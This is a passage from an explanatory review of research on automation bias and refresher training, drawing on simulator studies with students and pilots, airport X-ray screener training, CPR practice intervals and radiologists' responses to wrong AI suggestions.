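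However, commission errors were related to how people behaved when the aid was right. During the first nine faults, students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. An employer whose software keeps a similar log could find the people who most need training before anything goes wrong.

### Seeing the tool give wrong advice

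In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether experiencing one wrong diagnosis from an aid protects people against the next. The second of the paper's two experiments is the relevant one here, and involved 88 engineering students who came to the laboratory on three days. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe the same experiment in *Misuse of automation*, so the two publications are one piece of evidence. *Misuse of automation* adds that the students practised without the aid for about four hours and had to pass a 45-minute skills test before they could take part.

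On the final day, all the students practiced briefly with the aid, which made no mistakes during the practice, and were warned to cross-check it. In the main session, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. It then gave every student a series of correct diagnoses, either five in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that last diagnosis.

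| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier wrong diagnosis | Earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Taken together, the students who had already met a wrong diagnosis made less than a quarter as many commission errors as those who had not. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.03), but one more error among the students who had met the early failure would have pushed p above the usual threshold of 0.05.

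Nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. After two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, three students without the earlier experience and two with it accepted the wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues found no reliable effect of the number of correct diagnoses, so the benefit may not have faded, but groups of 22 are too small to tell. The overall figure may be a poor guide to how often such training should be repeated, because an operator will see far more than 20 correct recommendations between courses.

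The researchers base their claim that the benefit lasts on how thoroughly students checked the aid. In the two-hour sessions, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each correct diagnosis, against 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink over time. They did not take reliably longer to decide. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and then slowly recovered over the next ten, though it never reached the other group's level. An employer who tracked the effect of training with a trust questionnaire would therefore have seen it wearing off, even though the students were still checking just as thoroughly.

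The gap in checking is small, though, and even the less careful group opened more than nine-tenths of what they needed. These were paid volunteers whom the researchers had just trained and then warned to check. In an ordinary job, people who have done the same task for years might check much less to begin with. Training could then improve checking by more, but habit could also undo more of that improvement.

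Manzey and colleagues take the results as support for the model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which successes weaken the habit of checking and noticed failures strengthen it. They estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost through one wrong diagnosis. If checking followed trust, operators would need to see a failure every 20 cases or so to keep checking, which no training department could arrange. In the checking data, the effect of a failure seems to last longer than that, but the experiment ended too soon to show how much longer.

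The size of the effect is also unlikely to carry over to other settings. In the earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about 74% of people accepted the first wrong diagnosis they saw in the simulator. The figure was 43% in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and 20% among the students in their second experiment who had seen no earlier failure. The students in the second experiment had more practice and had passed a skill test, so knowing the underlying task better may have protected them. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and none was designed to test this explanation.

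The early wrong diagnosis was not strictly part of the training, because it came at the start of the main session, when the students believed the real work had begun. People might take a failure less seriously if they meet it in a classroom and suspect that the instructor planted it. In the Bahner experiment, however, the missed alarms occurred during practice, and their effect carried over to later work, at least on the same day.

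### Three routes to a commission error

People who accept wrong advice have often looked at the evidence. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the repair once the student agreed. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 students accepted it. The version of the aid made no reliable difference. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid got it right.

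Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped any of the readings they needed, and the other 11 had opened them all. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, apparently because they had seen something that did not fit. Those who accepted the diagnosis spent the same time on each reading as when the aid was right.

To find out more, the researchers stopped the simulation in the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. The 11 students who accepted the wrong advice had arrived there by three routes:

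- **Incomplete checking:** six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- **Looking without noticing:** four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was in fact much lower.
- **Discounting:** one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. He could not clearly explain why.

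Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings, which supports the idea that those who accepted it had not taken the information in. But some of those students may have seen the low nitrogen flow, accepted the diagnosis anyway, and later remembered the reading that would have justified it. Questions asked after a decision cannot fully distinguish between these explanations, and four people are a small basis for a category. However, the timing data from the first experiment also support the first explanation, and they do not depend on anyone's memory.

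Training is most likely to help with incomplete checking. In the log, students opened more of the necessary readings after they had met a wrong diagnosis. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults they could verify with two readings, but 91.1% for the most complicated faults, where they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. On these complicated faults, students with the most automated aid skipped the most steps. Training time is probably best spent on these laborious checks, since people do the easy ones anyway.

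Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Over the session, students learned what they could safely skip. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, and kept opening about 93% of the essential ones. Staff may reasonably ignore an instructor who insists that they examine everything every time. Teaching them which two or three pieces of evidence would settle the question seems more realistic.

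Training may have more difficulty helping people who look at the evidence without noticing that it contradicts the advice, because they are already following the rule to check. An order to verify every recommendation would not have helped the 11 students who opened every reading, and a manager who audited the log would have found nothing wrong. Seeing the tool fail might help here too, if it leads people to expect that the evidence could contradict the tool. But only two students who had seen the early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and the paper does not report how either of them came to accept it. It might be better still to have trainees practise on cases where the evidence contradicts the advice and say aloud what each reading is and whether it fits, but none of these experiments tested that.

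Discounting depends on whom or what a person believes, so someone who knows the tool's weaknesses and has good reason to trust their own reading of the evidence should be less inclined to defer to it. Discounting was rare in Berlin, but the readings there unmistakably contradicted the aid. Two blurred photographs of a face seldom contradict an algorithm so clearly, and an analyst with doubts could easily decide that it must have detected something she had missed.

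It is unclear how explaining the bias to Skitka's students reduced their errors. All the gauges stayed on the screen throughout, so there was no record of what the students looked at. After hearing about the bias, they may have checked the gauges more often, or checked them just as often but believed them more.

### From one afternoon to a yearly course

Failure exposure is the most promising form of training in these experiments, but an employer would have to change it considerably to use it as a refresher. The first difficulty is the failure rate. In the Bahner experiment, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice. A tool in daily use might fail once in several hundred cases, so instructors would have to stage failures or collect old ones. If trainees see far more failures in the course than at work, they may reject good advice, and the total number of errors could rise. The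 Berlin simulator was poorly suited to detecting this problem, because participants always had the evidence available and could confirm that the aid was right with a few clicks.

Trainees also need to find out when the automation has failed. In the simulator, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, and the experimenter reviewed results with the students every 20 minutes in the practice session with missed alarms. Everyday work seldom provides such feedback, so years of using an imperfect tool are not the same as failure exposure. An instructor can provide it by using cases with known answers and telling people how they did.

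Qualified staff might respond differently from students. They have seen the tool succeed thousands of times, so they may see one staged failure as an oddity. But they also know the work better and may grasp more quickly what the failure implies. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that complacency in real jobs develops over months and years, and that a laboratory has to compress this into a few hours.

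The largest gap is the lack of evidence on whether people keep checking after training and whether repeating the training helps. Skitka tested her students straight after their training, and the Berlin researchers tested their participants within hours of the failures they had encountered. Neither retested people a week or a month later, and neither repeated the training.

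## What does compulsory recurrent training in aviation show?

Airline pilots and airport X-ray screeners work with automation and have to retrain at fixed intervals, whereas the students in the laboratory studies of automation bias trained once and took their test the same day. Because everyone in these jobs must retrain, researchers can seldom compare people who retrain with people who do not. They have mostly tested what regularly retrained staff can do, or compared one kind of training with another.

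### What experienced pilots can still do by hand

Airline pilots typically return to a flight simulator once or twice a year to practise emergencies, such as an engine failure on take-off. An examiner checks that they can still handle these emergencies, and pilots who fail have to train again before they carry passengers.

Rules on recent experience treat some flying skills as more durable than others. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) links this difference to a 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months. The pilots could still handle the controls, but they had become much worse at mental skills such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position.

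Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. To find out whether this also erodes their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots from US airlines in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year.

The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft well. On the way in to the airport, with the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off, they strayed from their course on one of 48 assignments and from their altitude on five. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from their course and strayed from their altitude once, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the pilots said that they practised flying without these aids at least sometimes.

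The pilots did much worse at navigation. A computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route, and none of them practised working without it. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Fifteen tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use it, but the pilots failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

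The researchers also made some instruments fail and, without telling the pilots, disabled the system that would have warned them. This resembles the situation that leads to omission errors. The table shows how the pilots responded.

| | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
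| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or nearly stalled | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each failure, whereas Skitka's students missed many of the events that their aid did not announce. The pilots had more trouble handling the failures. Five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and all five left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they solved the problem, and one did so 13 times.

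Casner and colleagues asked the 16 pilots whether their airline's recurrent training included puzzling instrument readings. The seven who said it did at least sometimes performed no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. This is one of the few direct comparisons of refresher training with later errors, but it is weak evidence because a moderate benefit could go undetected in a group of 16 and the pilots described their training from memory. The researchers suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

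Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight about 20% of the time with the navigation computer running, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their mental skills in practice, and those who don't follow it lose them. The correlation fits that view, but it could also mean that some people are more easily distracted, with or without automation.

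If the researchers are right, everyday work could maintain these skills better than an occasional course. A pilot who works out the descent and then compares the answer with the computer's gets some practice on every flight. However, Casner and colleagues doubt whether training can make people more closely monitor a system that rarely fails.

### Emergencies that arrive on schedule

Compulsory checks are predictable because they have to be similar for everyone. Pilots usually know which emergencies they will face, and airlines can run practice sessions the same way. Casner and Geven criticised this in a 2013 study of airline training for abnormal events. Skills that pilots learn through predictable drills tend to transfer well to similar tests, but may fail in a real emergency, when pilots aren't told in advance what will go wrong.

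A Dutch simulator experiment tested a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, unlike the types they flew at work. Each pilot spent about half an hour practising 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated much the same runs in blocks. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The kind of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing for them, and after the first run of each pair they learned what the problem had been.

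All 20 pilots then faced a new combination of failures. One engine lost more than half of its power during take-off, and later the rudder almost stopped working. Nine of the ten pilots in the unpredictable-training group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable-training group. Four pilots in the predictable-training group lost control in the air.

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice with the same number of failures. The pilots in the unpredictable group probably did better because they had to work out what was wrong each time, and so learned how uneven engine power affects an aircraft at low speed. They took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who watched only the practice might have thought they were learning less. Both groups enjoyed the training about equally, so a feedback form would not have shown which version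 worked.

The training did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another test, the airspeed display gave false readings, which neither group had practised, and the two groups did about equally well. The pilots trained and took the tests in the same session, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage would last until the next simulator visit. The researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random.

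By the time of this experiment, regulators had decided to make training for surprise compulsory. Some airlines have also adopted "evidence-based training", which uses data from accidents and ordinary flights to help decide what pilots should practise. But pilots can still know in advance what a session will contain, even when its subjects are better chosen.

The same problem could easily arise with decision-support systems. If an instructor announces a session on false matches, trainees know to reject the matches they are shown. They practise rejecting bad advice but not recognising it among good advice, which is what their work requires.

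### Courses in teamwork

Airline crews also take regular courses in crew resource management, which teaches them to communicate, divide work and challenge each other's mistakes. Airlines introduced it after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the danger but was ignored or did not speak up firmly enough. This training is relevant to automation because a second pilot can catch an error only by checking for it and speaking up.

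Evaluations have generally found that crews like these courses, express better attitudes to teamwork afterwards and often work together better in the simulator. There is much less evidence that the courses prevent accidents. The attitudes can also fade. In 1999 the psychologist Robert Helmreich and his colleagues, who had surveyed airline crews for many years, reported that pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas declined over time, even when they took refreshers. This does not prove that their behaviour got worse too, since a pilot who is tired of the course may still speak up when it matters. But it suggests that repetition alone may not keep people committed to a way of working.

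### Twenty minutes a week of X-ray images

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day but almost never see a real bomb, and many objects look quite different in an X-ray than in life. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, or about 14 minutes a week.

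Most of this training takes place on a computer. In one widely studied program, X-Ray Tutor, the screener looks at a bag for up to 15 seconds, clicks on any threat and decides whether the bag is safe. The program then shows whether the answer was right and, if there was a threat, where it was. A 20-minute session contains 150 to 300 images. Threats first appear from an easy angle in a tidy bag. As the screener improves, the program rotates them, hides them behind other objects and puts them in more cluttered bags.

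Two European airports provided an unusually good test of this training, with 209 screeners at one and 163 at the other. At each airport, some screeners used X-Ray Tutor and the rest used a conventional program that had fewer images and did not adapt to the user. All were supposed to train for about 20 minutes a week. They took a test of 256 images, half of which contained a threat, at the start, after three months and after six months.

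After three months, the X-Ray Tutor groups scored just over one standard deviation higher than the comparison groups at both airports, which would put their average screener above about 85% of the comparison group. The researchers measured sensitivity (d′), so the gain was not just a greater readiness to call bags suspicious. Screeners who used the conventional program at the first airport did not improve at all in six months. Those who used a different conventional program at the second airport improved slightly in the first three months, with no reliable gain after that.

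If the reported training times are right, screeners in the first airport's conventional group trained for about as long as their colleagues but showed no measurable improvement. The airport could have shown an inspector a full record of completed training without showing whether anyone had become better at finding bombs. However, the researchers had computer logs only for X-Ray Tutor and relied on the security companies and the authority for the other groups' hours, so some of those screeners may have trained less than reported.

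Most of the improvement was in detecting bombs. At the start, screeners found bombs much harder to detect than guns, but after six months of X-Ray Tutor they detected bombs at least as well as guns. Detection of knives improved least. Screeners also got better at spotting objects that were not in the training program but were shaped like ones that were. At the first airport, detection improved after three months by 1.19 standard deviations for the trained objects and 0.92 for the similar untrained ones.

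These screeners were already qualified, so this was recurrent training. But much of what they learned was probably new to them, because many had seen few bombs in X-ray images before. The result shows that regular training can fill a gap left by initial training and daily work. It is weaker evidence on whether training can restore a skill that has faded.

The test also favoured X-Ray Tutor, because it ran on the same software and half of its threats came from the program's library, while the conventional program at the second airport contained none of them. Half of the test bags contained a threat, a far higher proportion than screeners see at work. Everyone was still training when they took the later tests, so nobody knows how quickly the gains would disappear if training stopped.

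A much larger study followed 5,717 screeners for four years, testing them annually while they did varying amounts of X-Ray Tutor training. Screeners who trained more were better at detecting all four types of threat. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe the gains as large up to about 50 hours of training and then levelling off. A screener training 20 minutes a week would reach 50 hours in just under three years, and one training the European minimum would take a little over four.

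Screeners may still need training after 50 hours, when their performance levels off, because later sessions could be what keeps it high. Testing this would mean letting some experienced screeners stop while others continued. It is also possible that keener screeners trained more and would have improved faster anyway, although this could not easily explain the differences at the two airports.

Adrian Schwaninger, a psychologist who worked on both of these studies and the other screener studies discussed here, has also been chairman of CASRA, a Swiss research centre that supplies X-Ray Tutor. A CASRA newsletter (2019) names him as chairman and describes the latest version of the program as "our new training system". This commercial connection does not make the results wrong, and they were similar at two airports, but a trial by people with no stake in the program would be more convincing.

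### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports also test screeners while they work. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was inserted. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

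These fictional threats are seeded test cases that appear in roughly 1% to 4% of bags. They give screeners practice at finding items they would otherwise rarely see, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. The system also gives each screener regular feedback and records who misses what for the airport. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set level, so some screeners receive refresher training because of their performance, in addition to scheduled training.

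In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of results from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million fictional threats. They compared screeners' scores on the fictional threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The score therefore gives some indication of how well a person detects real objects, but it is far from a complete measure.

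Scores on the fictional threats rose over the four years, and the average eventually passed 90%. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images, so it cannot simply be credited to the airport's training. A screener saw about 345 fictional threats in a typical half-year. They came from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year, so screeners must have seen many of them more than once. Some are also easy to recognise as fakes. In earlier research, screeners at an international airport thought that about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

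The rising scores also made it harder to identify screeners who needed help, because most now scored near the top. A rough but acceptable comparison between screeners took 93 fictional threats each in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend a much more reliable score before an employer sends someone for extra training. That would have taken 159 threats per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when four-fifths of screeners saw fewer than 324.

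The airport's records also contained only hits and misses, with no separate count of false alarms on harmless bags. The researchers therefore could not calculate d′, and some of the rise may have come from screeners becoming more suspicious.

### Trained screeners and automatic alarms

None of this training has much to do with automation. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied did not use automatic bomb detection on these X-ray machines. Newer machines are decision-support systems. They draw a red frame around anything that might be explosive, and the screener decides whether to accept the alarm.

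Chavaillaz and colleagues compared how well 30 certified screeners and 30 students detected guns and knives. Half of each group had an aid that could mark suspicious objects. Without the aid, the screeners' detection sensitivity (d′) was about twice the students' (2.29 against 1.15). The aid raised the students' d′ to 1.49 but left the screeners' almost unchanged at 2.33.

The screeners nevertheless agreed with the aid more often than the students did. They reported a threat after 76% of its alarms, compared with 58% for the students, and called the bag safe 96% of the time when it found nothing, compared with 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners judged the aid's reliability better, but a screener who can see the gun will agree with a correct alarm without thinking about the aid. The aid also never overlooked a weapon, so calling a bag safe when it found nothing was always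 correct, and the experiment could not show whether training protects people from omission errors.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how well 98 certified screeners at an international airport detected bombs, guns and knives hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices. One group worked without an aid. The other two had software that marked 12 of the 16 bombs and raised an alarm on about 9% of harmless images. One of these two groups saw the devices in a separate tray, as many airports require, and the other saw them inside the bag. The screeners knew the software's error rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback.

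| | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs marked by the software | 75% | 75% |
| Correct alarms that screeners rejected | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found by screener and software together | about 54% | about 39% |

The last row follows from the other three. Certified screeners using the software found fewer bombs than staff would have found by searching every bag it marked. The screeners rejected many correct alarms, which is underreliance, and missed most of the bombs the software missed.

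Overreliance on the software, to which Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed bombs, may be only part of the explanation. Screeners without the software found fewer bombs than the group that had it and saw the devices in trays, so they must have missed at least 46% of the bombs without any software to rely on. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs, which may have been unusually hard to see. Some of the errors were probably due to a lack of skill in recognising well-hidden bombs. Screeners learn to look for parts such as wires and detonators, and the electronics concealed them.

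The rejected alarms are more clearly a problem with how people respond to the software. Screeners accepted 58% of correct alarms and 13% of false ones when the devices were in trays, and 46% and 8% when they were in bags. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that screeners told correct alarms from false ones about equally well in both conditions (d′ of about 1.3), but wanted more evidence before they accepted an alarm on a full bag (the criterion rises from about 0.5 to about 0.75). More practice at recognising bombs might not change how much evidence they want.

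Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who get many false alarms begin to ignore real ones. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, found it in an earlier experiment with 122 screeners. When the software raised an alarm on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on hard-to-see threats.

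Real checkpoints are much worse in this respect, because almost no passenger carries a bomb. If software raises an alarm on 9% of harmless bags, 10,000 bags will produce about 900 false alarms and very probably no correct one. A screener who learns to dismiss alarms is responding to daily experience. Six hours of training in half a year would have to counteract thousands of such cases.

The training may not teach screeners how to use automation at all. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that screeners typically have no automatic support during computer-based training, even though the newest machines at work provide it. They practise finding threats, but not deciding whether to trust an alarm or continuing to search when the software has marked nothing. The poor results with automatic alarms therefore do not show that recurrent training fails to improve people's use of automation, because these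 screeners' regular training probably never covered it.

### Does aviation's safety record prove that retraining works?

Flying is extremely safe and pilots retrain constantly, as people who favour refresher training often point out, but the retraining may not explain much of the safety. Every airline pilot retrains, so researchers can't compare their accident rate with that of similar pilots who don't.

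The safety record also reflects many other improvements over the same decades. Engines became more reliable, and aircraft gained systems that warn crews about high ground and other aircraft. Weather forecasts, air traffic control, checklists and the reporting of near misses improved. Some of the automation that may weaken pilots' navigation skills has probably prevented accidents too.

Accidents are also too rare to show the effect of a particular course. Suppose an airline makes half a million flights a year and has a fatal accident once in every five million. It would expect one accident in ten years, or one in 20 if a new course halved the risk, so a decade without an accident would be quite likely either way. Researchers therefore use simulators, where they can make an engine fail 20 times in an afternoon.

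The argument is weaker still for screeners. If no bomb gets through a checkpoint in a year, the screeners may be good, but it is more likely that nobody tried to bring one through. Covert tests are more informative, and at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, about one in five prohibited items got through.

Aviation authorities do not treat the question as settled either. Fletcher (2017) reported to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority on the effectiveness of pilot training after investigators had cited training as a contributing factor in several accidents. Neither such accidents nor millions of safe flights show whether recurrent training works, because we don't know how many accidents there would have been without it.

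It would be reckless to stop retraining pilots just to measure the effect. It is safer to give everyone some training and vary its content or timing, as researchers did at the two airports and in the Dutch simulator. Both comparisons found large differences between courses that would have looked similar on a timetable.

### What other employers could borrow

The screeners' method should transfer best to jobs where people must recognise something visible that they rarely see. It needs a large collection of cases with known answers, immediate feedback and difficulty that rises with the trainee's ability. It also takes twenty minutes a week, which is about 17 hours a year for each person, or roughly one full-time job for every 100 staff. An hour of slides once a year is unlikely to produce the same results.

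An employer would also have to let people practise with the decision-support system switched on, which screener training tends to leave out. The cases should include correct advice, wrong advice and no alert when there is something to find, in an unpredictable order. This combines the variety that helped the Dutch pilots with the exposure to failures that helped the Berlin students, but neither group of researchers tested the combination, and the best evidence for each part comes from a single session.

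Pilots have advantages that most operators lack. Their simulators closely reproduce the job, an examiner watches them, and they can lose the right to fly if they perform badly. They also find out quickly when they have made a mistake, because the aircraft leaves its course or the stall warning goes off.

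## What does medicine show about retraining and computer advice?

Medical researchers have rarely studied retraining and wrong computer advice together. Several randomised trials have tested how often hospital staff should repeat their training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but these trials involve no decision-support system. Staff rehearse CPR on a manikin with sensors that show them their mistakes at once, much as simulators do for pilots. Other researchers have measured what doctors do when a computer gives them wrong advice, but the main studies of this don't include retraining.

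### How often should staff practise resuscitation?

Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned hospital nurses in Ontario to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session, a nurse gave a manikin CPR for two minutes, with visual feedback and a coach's comments. Nurses who fell short of "excellent" tried again, up to three attempts in all. "Excellent" meant that at least 90% of the chest compressions were 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, and that the nurse let the chest spring back fully each time.

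Only 5% of the nurses met this standard at the start, according to NOSM (2019), the medical school where Anderson teaches. A year later, the researchers tested all 167 nurses.

| Practice interval | Nurses who gave excellent CPR after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was reliably better than every other schedule. With an average of about 42 nurses in each group, the differences between the other three schedules could easily be due to chance. Anderson told NOSM that most health workers take a yearly course but often still struggle to give good CPR.

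The nurses who practised monthly had many more sessions than those who practised yearly, and had practised more recently when tested, so the trial can't separate these effects from the effect of spacing. This hardly matters to a hospital, because nurses on a monthly schedule will always have practised recently when a patient's heart stops. It matters more to anyone applying the result to a different skill, who wouldn't know whether to copy the interval or the amount of practice. Even monthly practice took little time, since three two-minute attempts a month add up to 72 minutes of CPR a year.

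An earlier randomised trial, *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance*, also supports monthly sessions. Students who practised for six minutes a month kept or improved their skills over a year, while the control group became markedly worse at pressing deeply enough between the ninth and twelfth months. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between practising every three months and every six, and suggest that every six months may be enough. Anderson also found similar results for those two schedules, but found a large gain from monthly practice, which Silva and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

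Research on CPR for children supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In the review *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, most studies used monthly or more frequent sessions and found improvement, while those with longer gaps had mixed results. Sessions lasted from two minutes to three and a half hours. According to the review, frequent sessions can also lead many people to drop out, and better performance on a manikin can't be directly linked to patient outcomes.

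### Why chest compressions suit short, frequent practice

A chest compression is the same movement every time, and the manikin measures each one. A nurse who presses too lightly can see that and press harder on the next compression. At the recommended rate, she makes at least 200 compressions in two minutes. Many nurses seldom give CPR at work, so they would get little practice without these sessions. When they do need the skill, they can easily tell because the patient has no pulse.

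Judging a computer's advice has almost none of these features. Every scan is different, and a radiologist might read only one or two in the time it takes to practise 200 compressions. If she accepts a wrong suggestion, she may find out months later, when the patient returns with a larger tumour, or she may never find out.

A hospital could still copy the instant feedback by training radiologists on cases with known answers, much as airports train screeners. The monthly interval is harder to copy because it comes from a manual skill that fades without use, whereas radiologists read scans every day.

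### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

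When the computer suggested the wrong category instead of the right one, radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion when the category was too high, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

These figures compare readings made with wrong advice to readings made with right advice, not to readings made without advice. Some of the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists may therefore come from losing the help of correct suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong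 advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but hospitals can't use it to predict how often this will happen.

The ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to make the system seem credible. Many workplaces probably introduce new software similarly, by demonstrating it on cases it gets right. In Berlin, by contrast, students who saw the aid make a mistake early on were less likely to accept a later mistake. The mammography experiment included no practice session with known errors, so it can't show whether one would have helped.

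Software can also mislead doctors by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Because this comparison includes unaided reading, it is better evidence that the software caused harm in those cases, although the study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

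Doctors may respond to advice from computers much as they do to advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Howard and colleagues found much the same with judgements of faces. A course that covers only the weaknesses of AI might leave doctors just as ready to accept a colleague's mistake.

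According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposes teaching users how the system produces its advice and making sure that they feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment did not test either remedy.

### Seniority is not a course

Several studies report that "training" or "experience" protects doctors from wrong advice. In most of them, these words refer to career stage, so those findings are not evidence that courses work.

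Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared ten radiology residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth. The senior ten had all completed a dedicated rotation in breast radiology as part of their ordinary clinical training. Each resident read written descriptions of 15 fictional cases, without images, along with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either about right or badly wrong.

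Junior residents recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right, but in only 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. In cases of cancer that the AI had rated too low, junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, which in a clinic would mean patients going without the right tests. Senior residents were much better at recognising a bad estimate. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the juniors.

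Much of this difference may come from skill at breast radiology. Even with a correct AI estimate, the junior residents put only 44% of the cancer cases in the right BI-RADS group, so many of them could not have checked the AI against their own reading. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, which would have made them easier for a skilled reader to spot. The study can't separate the effect of the breast rotation from that of the extra years, and neither was a course on using AI.

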